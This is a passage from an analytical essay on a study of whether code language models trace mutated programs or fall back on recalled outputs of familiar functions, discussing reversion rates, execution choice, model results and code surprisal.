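| `+ z` to `- z` | 0 | 31 | every number in `f` stays 0 |

All four mutants run every line, so the coverage rule cannot separate them and the choice between them is random. The mutant with `f[x + 1]` is clearly the best match. The one with `- z` passes the stricter rule but is nearly trivial, since a model can answer 0 without tracking anything. The one with `x -= 1` depends on negative positions even more than the published mutant does. A tester could add conditions to exclude these two, but would lose more mutants elsewhere.

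Of the six `slice` mutants that tied on coverage, only `i <= start` passes the stricter rule. It has 16 steps and eight conditions, the same as the original. If each operator may change only to its nearest alternative, no mutant passes and `slice` has to be left out of the test.

The loss over a whole collection could be large. Liu and colleagues sorted problems into simple and complex groups using nine measures. Requiring five measures to agree, the minimum they allowed, left 741 problems in each group, and requiring all nine left 217. Sorting problems is a different task from pairing programs, but additional conditions would probably eliminate mutants in a similar way. This would matter less for HumanEval programs than for MBPP programs, which each yield only about half as many usable mutants.

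Requiring equal step counts would also change which kinds of mutants remain. Changing a number or an arithmetic operator often doesn't change the path through the program, while changing a comparison usually makes a loop run once more or skips a branch. The requirement would therefore remove many off-by-one edits, such as changing `>=` to `>`. These edits are among the most useful in the test because the mutant looks so much like the familiar program.

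A milder rule would use coverage first and break ties by the closest step count instead of at random. This would lose no pairs, and it would have excluded both published mutants whose edits changed the number of steps, provided the wider set of replacements was allowed for `slice`. Testers could also keep every pair and report the gap separately for mutants that take fewer steps than their originals and those that take more. If models did worse even on mutants with shorter runs, smaller values and no unusual rules, added difficulty would be unlikely to explain the gap.

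## How answers are scored and what the scores can show

Many kinds of mistake could produce the same drop in accuracy from the originals to the mutants, so Yang and colleagues also record which wrong answer the model gave. On the mutant of `slice`, a model that answers [30, 40, 50] has given the original function's output, while one that answers [50] has made some other mistake.

### The four rates

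The model sees the original and the mutant in separate requests, so it can't compare them. Let *a* be its answer for the original program P, and *a*′ its answer for the mutant P′, both on the input x. The four rates are:

original correctness = share of answers with *a* = P(x)

reversion on originals = share of answers with *a* = P′(x)

mutation correctness = share of answers with *a*′ = P′(x)

reversion on mutants = share of answers with *a*′ = P(x)

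For `slice`, the answer [30, 40, 50] is correct for the original and a reversion for the mutant, while [40, 50] is correct for the mutant and a reversion for the original. The answer [30, 40] is wrong for both programs and isn't a reversion for either. No answer can be both correct and a reversion for the same program, because the selection procedure keeps only pairs with different outputs.

A language model picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Yang and colleagues collect five responses to each program and use the fraction that match as the score. If four of the five answers to the mutant of `slice` are [30, 40, 50] and one is [40, 50], the pair contributes 0.8 to reversion and 0.2 to correctness. They then average these scores over all pairs.

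This is the simplest case of pass@k, a measure from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval. It estimates the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes its tests, given n samples of which c passed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c ÷ n, the fraction Yang and colleagues use.

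They kept the randomness low for most models but set it higher for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models (models trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering), because low randomness can make these models repeat themselves endlessly. They also cut off responses from two older model families at 4,096 tokens, since longer ones had turned out to be loops. A response without a final answer matches neither output, so it lowers correctness without adding to reversion.

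### Boolean outputs

Reversion means little when a program can return only True or False. The two versions must return different outputs, so any wrong answer is automatically the other version's output. Yang and colleagues exclude these programs from both reversion rates but keep them in the correctness rates.

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem. The name of the function `correct_bracketing` suggests that it checks whether brackets match, but its first lines return False whenever the text contains a closing bracket. Given the text "()", GPT-4 noticed the closing bracket, decided that it didn't count because it came after an opening one, and got the answer wrong. Its written steps suggest that it was following the purpose of the function instead of the code. A reader couldn't tell this from the answer alone, because any other mistake could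 have led to the same wrong answer.

Yes-or-no answers also reflect a model's general habits, such as favouring one answer. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) excludes yes-or-no questions from its test of models that read images, because these models tend to answer yes.

Leaving out Booleans removes only the extreme case. A binary search in a list of three elements can return only 0, 1, 2 or -1, so if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect values, a third of them will be reversions.

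### What reversion adds to accuracy

A model that traces the mutant but makes errors might drop an element, start a loop one position late or lose count, so its wrong answers should vary, even among the five responses to one program. A model that recognises the familiar function and gives that function's usual output will make one particular mistake, probably in several of the five responses. Both models lose accuracy, but only the second will show much reversion.

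Alzahrani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images. They edited pictures of familiar things to make a count unusual, such as giving a rabbit four ears, and asked 16 models to count. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, and in 77% of the errors on edited images, the models gave the usual count. The questions offered four options, which makes it easier to pick the usual count by chance, but the share was still about 74% when the models had to supply the number themselves. People scored 97.5% on the edited images, so these can't have been much harder to count. Yang and colleagues have no human comparison, which is one reason the match in complexity matters so much in their study.

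Gu, Li and colleagues had already measured reversion in one direction on code. They had models write solutions to programming tasks, kept wrong solutions that passed some weak checks, and asked models for these programs' outputs without showing the task descriptions. When a wrong program's output differed from a correct program's, Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek's 33B model and GPT-3.5 frequently gave the correct program's output, sometimes more often than the wrong program's actual output. GPT-4 made this error much less often.

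Their experiment also has a control that Yang and colleagues' procedure excludes. A wrong program still returns the right output on some inputs, and the models did much better on those. If the wrong programs had merely been hard to trace, accuracy should have been low on both kinds of input. A tester could add this control to mutants by also using inputs on which the original and the mutant agree, but would need to choose them carefully. With start and end both 3, for example, both versions of `slice` return an empty list, which is probably easier to predict than a list of two or three numbers.

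Reversion can detect recall only if the model has something to recall. An older measure from reading comprehension takes this into account. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), researchers replaced the answer in a passage with a substitute and checked whether models still gave the original answer. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change, and calculated

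memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers).

For mutants, the equivalent would be reversions divided by the sum of reversions and correct answers, counting only pairs where the model got the original right. Yang and colleagues don't apply this restriction. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the ratio can't distinguish a model's behaviours on questions where it may never have known the original answer. Low reversion on randomly generated list programs is ambiguous in the same way, because a model probably has no usual output to recall for them.

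### Why reversion on originals is a useful baseline

The two versions of a program often return similar outputs, so an ordinary mistake by the model can produce the other version's output. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the function `countWays` returns 3 for a list of eight numbers. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, answered 1, 2, 4 and 5 in different attempts. One would expect such scattered errors if the function is hard for the model.

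But several of GPT-4's wrong answers are also the outputs of one-edit mutants. Changing `<= i` to `< i` in this function makes it return 4, changing `>= i` to `> i` makes it return 5, and changing `n + 1` to `n - 1` makes it return 2. If a tester had paired `countWays` with any of these mutants, one of these answers would have counted as a reversion, although GPT-4 had been given the original.

Reversion on originals measures how often this happens. A model given a familiar program is unlikely to recall an unfamiliar variant of it, so these matches should mostly be accidental.

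The counts in the next table are invented. Two models each give 500 answers for original programs and 500 for mutants, using 100 pairs of an original and its mutant, none with Boolean outputs.

| Invented counts | A, originals | A, mutants | B, originals | B, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 300 | 450 | 300 |
| Other version's output | 10 | 160 | 10 | 40 |
| Any other wrong answer | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |

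Models A and B are both correct on 90% of originals and 60% of mutants, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Both revert on 2% of originals. On mutants, model A reverts in 32% of answers and model B in 8%.

Model B's 8% is four times its baseline, which looks like a sign of recall. But B also made four times as many errors on the mutants, 200 instead of 50, and a fifth of its errors matched the other version's output in both cases. More errors simply meant more accidental matches. For model A, the share rose from a fifth to four fifths. Suppose that *r* of A's 200 errors on mutants came from recall and that a fifth of the rest matched by accident. Then

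*r* + (200 − *r*) ÷ 5 = 160, so *r* = 150.

Recall would account for 150 of the 500 answers, or 30 points, which is the whole gap.

Yang and colleagues compare the two reversion rates directly, as shares of all answers. Comparing them as shares of errors is fairer when a model makes many more errors on one version, but this requires enough errors on the original programs, and the newest models they tested made almost none. The calculation also assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions. This assumption fails if a model traces the code but misreads an unexpected `>` as the more usual `>=`.

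### What each pattern of scores suggests

| Correctness | Reversion on mutants | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher on originals | Well above the baseline | The model recognises the originals and gives their usual outputs |
| Much higher on originals | Near the baseline | The mutants are harder to trace, or their unfamiliar code confuses the model without suggesting a particular answer |
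| About equal | Near the baseline | The model traces both versions, or the two versions are equally familiar or unfamiliar |
| About equal | As high as on originals, and both high | Slips easily turn one output into the other |

Yang and colleagues say that a large gap with high reversion is consistent with the originals being in distribution, the mutants being out of distribution, and the model matching patterns. They don't discuss a large gap with low reversion, the case where separate results for mutants with shorter and longer runs would be most useful.

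Equal scores on a program and its mutant don't by themselves show that a model generalises. For example, both versions of the random list program, whose mutant picks position 2 instead of position 3, are unfamiliar, so a model's score on either depends on how well it can follow Python. On programs like this, one of the oldest models tested and the newest both had no gap, although the older model got about a quarter of both versions right and the newest got nearly all of both.

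When the original is a common function, high scores on both the original and the mutated version are still ambiguous. The model may have followed unfamiliar code correctly, or the mutation may have produced another common function whose output the model could also recall.

### Execution choice

Yang and colleagues designed a second test, execution choice, to separate these cases. The prompt contains both versions, labelled A and B, and a single input, and doesn't mention mutation. The model has to choose the program it is more confident reasoning about and predict that program's output. A choice of the original scores 1, a choice of the mutant scores 0, and the average is the model's preference. Yang and colleagues also calculate correctness and reversion for the chosen program, where reversion now means giving the output of the program the model did not choose.

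A model should usually choose the original over the edited version if the edit made the program less familiar, and choose each about half the time if the two are equally familiar. So a model that prefers the originals but scores equally well on both versions has probably coped with less familiar programs, which would be evidence of generalisation. This assumes that a model's preference reflects familiarity.

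Models also tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the least affected model and 53% for the most affected. The favoured position can also differ. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small model, compared answers to software tasks more accurately when the correct answer came second.

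For this reason, Yang and colleagues run each pair twice and swap the order. A model that always picks program A then has a preference of exactly 50%. That is also the score of a model with no preference, and of one that firmly prefers the original in half the pairs and the mutant in the other half. If some pairs follow position and the rest always go to the original, then

preference = share of pairs where it always picks the original + ½ × share where it follows position.

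A preference of 80% could therefore mean that the model chose the original in both orders for 60% of pairs and chose by position for the other 40%. Yang and colleagues report only the average, not how often the model kept its choice after the swap, which would resolve the ambiguity.

A strong preference also leaves few answers about mutants. On the list functions that GPT-4o wrote, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model from Alibaba, chose the mutant only about 3% of the time, or in roughly 20 answers. For those answers, its correctness rate was 40.0% and its reversion rate was 69.2%. The two add up to more than 100% because only the reversion rate leaves out Boolean outputs. Because the model chose these cases itself, the rates aren't directly comparable with those from execution prediction.

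### The prompts

Yang and colleagues adapted their execution prediction prompt from Jain and colleagues. The answer must be a plain value, not an expression or a function call. In both tests, every model gets the instruction to run the code exactly as written, even if it is incorrect. This instruction matters for measuring reversion, because a model that understood a mutant but corrected its supposed typo would give the original program's output.

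The instruction does not warn the model that someone has altered the program. A warning might help a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered, accuracy on the edited images rose by 4.3 points.

Gu, Li and colleagues gave a stronger hint. Their HumanEval prompt for open models included a function called `add_one` that adds 2, and gave 19 as the correct answer for an input of 17. The models still often answered as if a wrong program were correct, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain most of those errors.

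For execution prediction, models without special training in reasoning also get one worked example. It goes line by line through a function called `performOperation`, which doubles the text "hi" and adds a letter at each end. Unlike `add_one`, the name `performOperation` suggests no particular output, so the example doesn't show the model that names can mislead. Reasoning models get no example because Yang and colleagues wanted to let them reason in their own way. In execution choice, GPT-4o gets no example either, because having one stopped it from writing out its steps.

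Models can score much higher when they write out their reasoning. On LiveCodeBench's execution task, Jain and colleagues measured 39.1% for GPT-4o when it answered directly and 91.0% when it reasoned step by step. For DeepSeek's 33B instruction-tuned model, the scores were 26.6% and 31.7%. Differences between models may therefore partly reflect how well each prompt got them to reason. The gap between a single model's scores on originals and mutants is less affected, because both versions use the same prompt.

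## What ten models did on original and mutated programs

Yang and colleagues tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. Three are reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, and QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team. The other seven are conventional models without reasoning training: two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o. The conventional models scored 20 to 54 points lower on mutants of familiar functions than on the originals, and most of their errors were probably reversions. The reasoning models lost at most about 4 points.

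### Where the programs came from

GPT-4o suggested 100 well-known operations on lists of integers, such as merging two lists or finding their common elements, and described each in a line. The prompt ruled out randomness and imports and allowed at most two or three variants of any one kind of operation. The researchers added ten sorting algorithms and two search algorithms, for a total of 112 functions. GPT-4o then wrote the code from the descriptions, using few built-in functions so that the logic would be explicit, and proposed three short inputs for each function. This gave 336 program-input pairs, before those with no usable mutant were removed.

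GPT-4o wrote the functions, so they are close to the code it would predict. This could have given it an advantage on the originals, but five other models also scored above 99% on them.

The unfamiliar programs come from a small language for processing lists. Its operations include `append`, `tail` (drop the first element), `init` (drop the last), `index` (pick the element at a position), `map` (apply an operation to every element) and `if`. It also has comparisons, logical operators and the integers from -1 to 5. Each program is one nested expression. The sampler starts with a blank that must hold a list and picks an operation for it at random. The operation's arguments are new blanks, which the sampler fills in the same way until only inputs, numbers and empty lists remain.

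The sampler weights its choices. `if` and `map` each have a weight of 5, `extend` (join one list to another) has 0.05, and everything else has 1. For a blank that could hold only `if`, `map`, `append`, `init`, `tail` or an empty list, the weights would add up to 14, so the sampler would pick `if` with a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

One sampled program takes two lists, `a1` and `a2`. Written as a nested expression, it is roughly

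if (first element of `a1`) > 1, then map (take the last element) over (append `a1` to an empty list), else tail (tail `a2`).

A translator turns this into ordinary Python. Each `tail` becomes `a2.pop(0)`, the `map` becomes a `for` loop, and the function is named `f1`. When `a1` is [3, 0, 4], the first element is greater than 1, so the function returns [4].

To filter out broken or trivial programs, the researchers required each program to use all its inputs, run without error on three random inputs, and not return the same output for all three. Programs also couldn't compare an expression with itself or have two identical branches. The researchers sampled 4,000 valid programs and chose 100, spread evenly over lengths from 4 to 24 lines. Each program has three inputs, which gives 300 program-input pairs.

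Yang and colleagues argue that these programs are unlikely to be in training data because so many similar programs are possible. Writing `f1` takes 15 choices, if each operation, number and input counts as one. With three options for each choice, there would be 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, programs of the same shape. Yang and colleagues did not search any training data. Their argument applies only to whole programs, since the pieces, such as dropping a first element or looping over a list, are common in Python.

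The third source is LeetCode. For each contest question, the researchers collected up to 20 of the top-ranked Python solutions, removed those that failed a public test or duplicated another solution's structure, and randomly chose up to three of the rest. Each chosen solution is between 100 and 800 characters long. LiveCodeBench's upper limit was 500, and Yang and colleagues raised it because newer models had improved.

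The models' approximate knowledge cutoffs run from September 2023 to August 2024. A cutoff of August 2024 means that the training data ended before that month began. The test uses 184 items from contests between May and August 2023, before every cutoff, and 190 from August 2024 to January 2025, after every cutoff. It leaves out the eleven months in between, which would be old for some models and new for others.

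### Familiar functions and random programs

The table gives execution prediction results, in percent, for five of the ten models. "Common" refers to the functions GPT-4o wrote, and "sampled" refers to the random list programs.

| Model | Common, original | Common, mutant | Reversion on common mutants | Sampled, original | Sampled, mutant | Reversion on sampled mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
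| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B scores 8 points below GPT-4o on the original functions and 43 points below on their mutants. On the mutants, DeepSeek-Coder gives the original function's output more often than the correct one.

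No model had a comparable gap on the sampled programs. The largest, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was 3.5 points. This makes the sampled programs useful as a control. An edit to a random program can't make it much less familiar, so the gap on sampled programs mainly measures how much harder the edit makes a program to trace. Subtracting it from the gap on common functions should leave the effect of unfamiliarity:

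effect of unfamiliarity ≈ gap on common functions − gap on sampled programs.

| Model | Gap on common functions | Gap on sampled programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54.4 | 0.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.2 | -1.5 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.9 | -2.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.8 | -1.2 | 3.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | -0.1 |

The subtraction is valid only if a typical edit adds the same difficulty in both collections, which may not be true. The sampled programs contain no `break` or `continue` and apparently no arithmetic, so their edits must mostly change a number, a comparison or a logical operator. Their loops run once for each element of a list. In a common function such as binary search, an edit can change how often a loop runs or which element it checks next. Some of the 22 points for GPT-4o could therefore come from difficulty that edits add to common functions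 but not to the sampled programs.

If the mutations lowered accuracy only by making the programs harder, they would have to make them much harder. GPT-4o got 80.1% of the mutated common functions right, compared with 91.3% of the sampled programs. Six of the seven conventional models did worse on the mutants, which are lightly edited textbook functions with readable names, than on random programs with no evident purpose. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the weakest. The comparison is loose because the two collections differ in length and style. Still, one would not expect mutants to be harder than random code if their familiar look merely didn't help. The result makes more sense if the familiar look misleads the model.

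Model size doesn't explain the much better results of the reasoning models. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B come from the same company and are the same size, but QwQ-32B got 95.7% of the mutated common functions right, compared with 73.4%. Training to reason is the obvious explanation, although QwQ-32B could also write answers of any length, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a limit of 4,096 tokens.

### Most errors were reversions

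Added difficulty can explain why a model makes more errors on mutants, but not, by itself, which errors it makes. On the mutated common functions, DeepSeek-Coder-33B was wrong in 62.7% of answers and reverted in 54.0%, which suggests that 86% of its errors were reversions. The same calculation gives 98% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 80% for GPT-4o.

These shares are too high, because the two rates have different denominators: only reversion leaves out the pairs with Boolean outputs. If a fraction *b* of the pairs is Boolean, reversions on the others make up

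(1 − *b*) × reversion rate ÷ error rate

of all errors. Yang and colleagues do not report *b*. However, DeepSeek-Coder-7B's percentages in the execution choice test fit 97 answers about mutants, 78 of them for programs without Boolean outputs, so *b* may be about a fifth. The corrected shares are then 69% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 78% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 64% for GPT-4o. All three stay above half as long as *b* is below 37%.

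The sampled programs return only lists, so they need no correction. DeepSeek-Coder-33B was wrong on 54.5% of the sampled mutants, nearly as often as on the common ones, but only 14% of those errors were reversions. The share was even lower for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (6%) and GPT-4o (3%). These models do fail on hard programs, but their wrong answers rarely match the other version's output.

Common functions often return a small integer, so accidental matches should be more frequent there than among lists. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's errors on the original common functions give a baseline. It was wrong in 8.3% of answers and gave the mutant's output in 2.3%, so about 28% of its errors matched by accident. If the same share of its ordinary errors on mutants matched by accident, then recall accounts for *r* points, where

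*r* + 0.28 × (62.7 − *r*) = 54.0, so *r* ≈ 51.

That is nearly the whole 54-point gap. The figure is rough because the denominators differ. The same estimate can't be made for GPT-4o because it made no errors on the original programs.

Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models got more mutants right, with 58.7% for the 7B version, 70.3% for 14B and 73.4% for 32B. Reversion fell from 29.7% at 7B to 22.4% at 14B, then rose to 26.1% at 32B. The 32B model seems to have made fewer mistakes of other kinds than the 14B model, but about as many reversions.

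### LeetCode before and after the cutoffs

The LeetCode solutions allow a comparison between using programs written after a model's cutoff and mutating programs, which are both ways to make a test unfamiliar. The table gives correctness in percent.

| Model | Before cutoff, original | Before cutoff, mutant | After cutoff, original | After cutoff, mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.8 | 24.0 | 34.5 | 25.5 |
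| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 77.9 | 89.4 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| o3-mini | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

For GPT-4o, the two methods lead to different conclusions. It scores only 1.8 points lower on unedited solutions from after the cutoff than on those from before it, so a tester who relied on dates would conclude that it reads new code about as well as old code. Mutating the new solutions lowers its score by another 9.8 points. GPT-4o can't have trained on those solutions, so memory of them can't explain that gap. Yang and colleagues infer that a late date is not enough to make a program unfamiliar.

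The mutants also help test whether scores fall after the training cutoff because newer contest questions are harder. Averaged over the seven conventional models, correctness on the originals falls from 66.6% before the cutoff to 59.4% after it, while correctness on the mutants barely changes, from 53.3% to 53.6%. If the newer solutions were harder to trace, their mutants should be harder too, so the drop on the originals looks like lost familiarity. The control is imperfect, however, because mutants of memorised solutions should be the most misleading. That would lower scores on the older mutants and could hide an increase in difficulty among the newer ones.

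For some models, reversion suggests that the gaps before and after the cutoff have partly different causes. Before the cutoff, GPT-4o gave the other version's output in 16% of its errors on originals and 55% of its errors on mutants. After the cutoff, the shares were similar, at 35% and 42%. The calculation used for the common functions attributes about 10 points of GPT-4o's 13-point gap before the cutoff to recall, but only about 2 points of its 10-point gap after it. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, it attributes 18 of 23 points to recall before the cutoff and 2 of 9 after. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, it still attributes 4 of the 7 points after the cutoff to recall.

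After the cutoff, reversion on mutants usually still exceeds reversion on originals, by 1 to 5 points, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that models match common patterns even in code they have not seen. For most of the conventional models, most of this excess remains after allowing for the larger number of errors on mutants. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B keeps about 3.8 of its 4.6 points, and four others keep more than half. GPT-4o keeps only about 1.5 of 4.9 points, and most of its ten-point gap is other wrong answers, which harder mutants could also explain. These estimates are rough because an unknown number of outputs are Boolean, the paper gives no margins of error, and up to three items share each contest question.

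The reasoning models made too few errors for any of these effects to be large. o3-mini scored at least 99.8% in all four columns. DeepSeek-R1 made slightly more errors. On mutants from before the cutoff, it was wrong in 4.2% of answers and reverted in 3.6%, so most of its errors there appear to have been the kind that recall would produce.

### Longer programs

Yang and colleagues also plotted the scores against program length in lines. Correctness on the original common functions stays high at every length, but on their mutants it falls as the programs get longer, and reversion rises. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, the gap between originals and mutants reaches 80 points at around 15 lines, with 77% reversion. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o show a milder version of this pattern.

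Scores on the original functions stay flat as the functions get longer, which is surprising because tracing a longer program gives a model more chances to make a mistake. On the sampled programs, DeepSeek-Coder's scores drop quickly with length, and the other conventional models' scores drop more slowly. A model that fails on 15 lines of random list code but almost never on 15 lines of textbook code is probably not tracing the textbook code.

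For example, a model that recognises a sorting function could give the right answer by sorting the input itself, however many lines the function has. If the function compares neighbouring elements and swaps them when the left one is larger, changing `>` to `<` makes it sort in descending order. On [3, 1, 2], the mutant returns [3, 2, 1], but a model relying on recognition would still answer [1, 2, 3]. Longer functions may also have more recognisable purposes than short ones, so length may not be the only cause of the trend.

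LeetCode solutions fall in between. The conventional models become less accurate on both originals and mutants as the programs get longer. Reversion increases with mutant length for solutions from before the cutoff, but length makes no clear difference for newer solutions, which again suggests that recall matters less for them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stay near the top at every length in all the collections, but none of these programs is long.

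### Which version the models preferred

In execution choice, each model saw the original and mutated programs and chose the one it was more confident about. The figures below are the percentage of times each model chose the original, where 50 means no overall preference.

| Model | Common functions | Sampled programs | LeetCode before cutoff | LeetCode after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 83.0 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
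| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 96.8 | 49.2 | 93.3 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.1 | 54.9 | 93.6 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 96.4 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 50.8 | 89.4 | 85.0 |

On sampled programs, all ten models' choices between the original and the mutant are within 6 points of an even split, so an edit to an unfamiliar program does not make models avoid it. On common functions they clearly prefer the original. Even o3-mini does, although it got almost every mutant right when it could not choose between the versions, so its equal scores on the two don't mean that it found them equally familiar. Yang and colleagues take the combination of a strong preference and equal accuracy as evidence that the reasoning models generalise to unfamiliar programs.

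The preference for originals also holds for LeetCode solutions written after the cutoff, at 85.6% for GPT-4o and 85.0% for o3-mini. This is more direct evidence than the reversion rates that new human code still resembles the models' training data.

The prompt for most of the conventional models includes a flawed worked example, which compares two versions of a function that changes the case of letters. The reason given in the sample answer is that one version "looks similar to how one might implement the capitalize() function", which is in effect an instruction to choose the program that resembles a familiar function. GPT-4o and the reasoning models received no example and still chose the original common function at least 95% of the time, so the preference doesn't depend on it. The example may have raised the other six models' figures by an unknown amount.

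The less capable models had weaker preferences, although they reverted more. DeepSeek-Coder-7B chose the original common function 79.0% of the time. It may have had a real preference in fewer pairs or picked by position more often.

Conventional models other than GPT-4o performed badly when they did choose a mutated common function. GPT-4o-mini was right in 41.2% of these cases, compared with 68.1% in execution prediction, and its reversion rate was 59.3%, up from 28.5%. Yang and colleagues see this as further evidence of pattern matching. A simpler possibility is that the model named one program and traced the other. The original was in the prompt, so the model could have produced the original's output by tracing it as well as by recalling it. Having two programs in the prompt did make the task harder in some cases. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's correctness on original sampled programs fell from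 45.8% with one program in the prompt to 26.8% with two, which Yang and colleagues attribute to trouble with the second program.

The stronger models almost never chose a mutant, so their scores on chosen mutants are based on very few answers. DeepSeek-R1 chose the mutated common function in 5.0% of runs and was right in 95.7% of those. These percentages fit 22 correct answers out of 23, in about 460 runs. With two runs for each pair, that implies about 230 pairs, so roughly a third of the original 336 may have been dropped for lack of a usable mutant. Assuming the same number of runs, GPT-4o's perfect score on chosen mutants comes from about nine answers.

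### A record of early 2025

Yang and colleagues posted these results in April 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the protocol on newer models. Researchers have since studied related questions. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) made similar edits to CRUXEval programs and measured accuracy. Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs or made behaviour-preserving edits, and Saghatchian and colleagues asked models which edit had changed a program's behaviour.

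We would learn little about the strongest models by rerunning the test on the same programs. o3-mini already scored at least 98.5% on the originals and mutants in every collection, so a better model could barely score higher, and two models of very different ability could get the same score. A useful rerun would need harder programs. The sampler can produce them by nesting operations more deeply than the four or five levels used here, and the limits on the length and running time of LeetCode solutions could be raised again.

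## Whether a small edit puts a program out of distribution

Yang and colleagues conclude that an edit moves a common function out of distribution. They infer this from the models' scores and preferences, but the conclusion is also meant to explain those results, so the argument is circular. To avoid this, we need evidence about the programs themselves. The edited text may be improbable, or it may still look like a program that returns something else. The second explanation is much better supported.

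### How improbable one changed token is

A language model gives each token a probability, based on the code around it. The usual measure of how surprising a stretch of N tokens is to the model is its entropy, the average number of bits per token:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token | surrounding code)

A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1/32 adds five.

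Faulty code is, on average, more surprising to a language model than other code. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) used a simple model that counts short sequences of tokens to measure the lines removed by 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects. For fixes that removed at most two lines, the faulty lines were about 1.7 bits per token more surprising than other lines, which makes a typical token about a third as probable. The replacement lines were about 1.6 bits less surprising than the faulty ones.

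The two groups still overlap heavily. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations, so if both groups follow a bell curve, a random faulty line is more surprising than a random sound one about 65% of the time. For fixes that removed up to 30 lines, the figure falls to about 57%.

Some faults look ordinary. In one case, a programmer copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. Because the project already contained that line, it had low surprisal under the model, 5.75 bits less than the correct version.

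Results were similar for CodeBERT, a larger model trained on more than six million software projects. In *CODEBERT-NT*, Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) hid tokens one at a time and checked how well CodeBERT could fill them in. Ranking lines by how badly it predicted their tokens found faulty lines better than a random order did, and slightly better than models that count token sequences.

A mutation tool doesn't choose its edits the way people make mistakes, but an edited line can still be ordinary Python. In binary search, for example, changing `while left <= right` to `while left < right` can make the function return -1 when it searches for 5 in `[1, 3, 5]`. But `while left < right` is the correct condition in another common version of binary search, so the model can detect the fault only by relating the condition to the lines that set and move `right`.

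A single edit also has little effect on a program's average surprisal per token. Suppose a function has 60 tokens that average one bit each, and an edit adds five bits at one token. That token becomes 32 times less probable, but the function's average rises only from 1.00 to 1.08 bits. A randomly sampled program probably contains surprising choices throughout, so by this measure the mutant of `slice` is much closer to the original than to the random list programs.

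How surprising a mutant looks is also something a tester can control. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016), in *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, score a mutant by comparing the probability of the edited code with that of the original:

score = log (P(edited code) ÷ P(original code))

They favour the mutants with the lowest scores because they expect unnatural code to resemble real bugs. Someone testing language models could use the same score to separate surprising mutants from unsurprising ones. If models reverted equally often on both, improbable text would not be the cause of the reversions. The paper by Yang and colleagues doesn't report these probabilities, but anyone with enough computing power could calculate them for the seven of its ten models that are openly available.

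### Known training code after an edit

If models had stored common functions word for word, a small edit might break the match. Research on detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data offers an indirect check. In *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected 9,600 functions, half from public training collections and half from code published after the release of all eight models they tested. They edited the training functions without changing their behaviour and compared detection methods.

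The simplest method assumes that a model gives a higher average probability to code it trained on. ReCaLL, the best of the nine methods, measures how the probability of a piece of code changes when unrelated new code is placed before it. Each figure below is the chance that a method ranks a random training function above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit to the training functions | StarCoder2-7B, probability | StarCoder2-7B, ReCaLL | DeepSeek-Coder-33B, probability | DeepSeek-Coder-33B, ReCaLL |
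|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.830 | 0.634 | 0.806 |
| New formatting | 0.600 | 0.839 | 0.617 | 0.800 |
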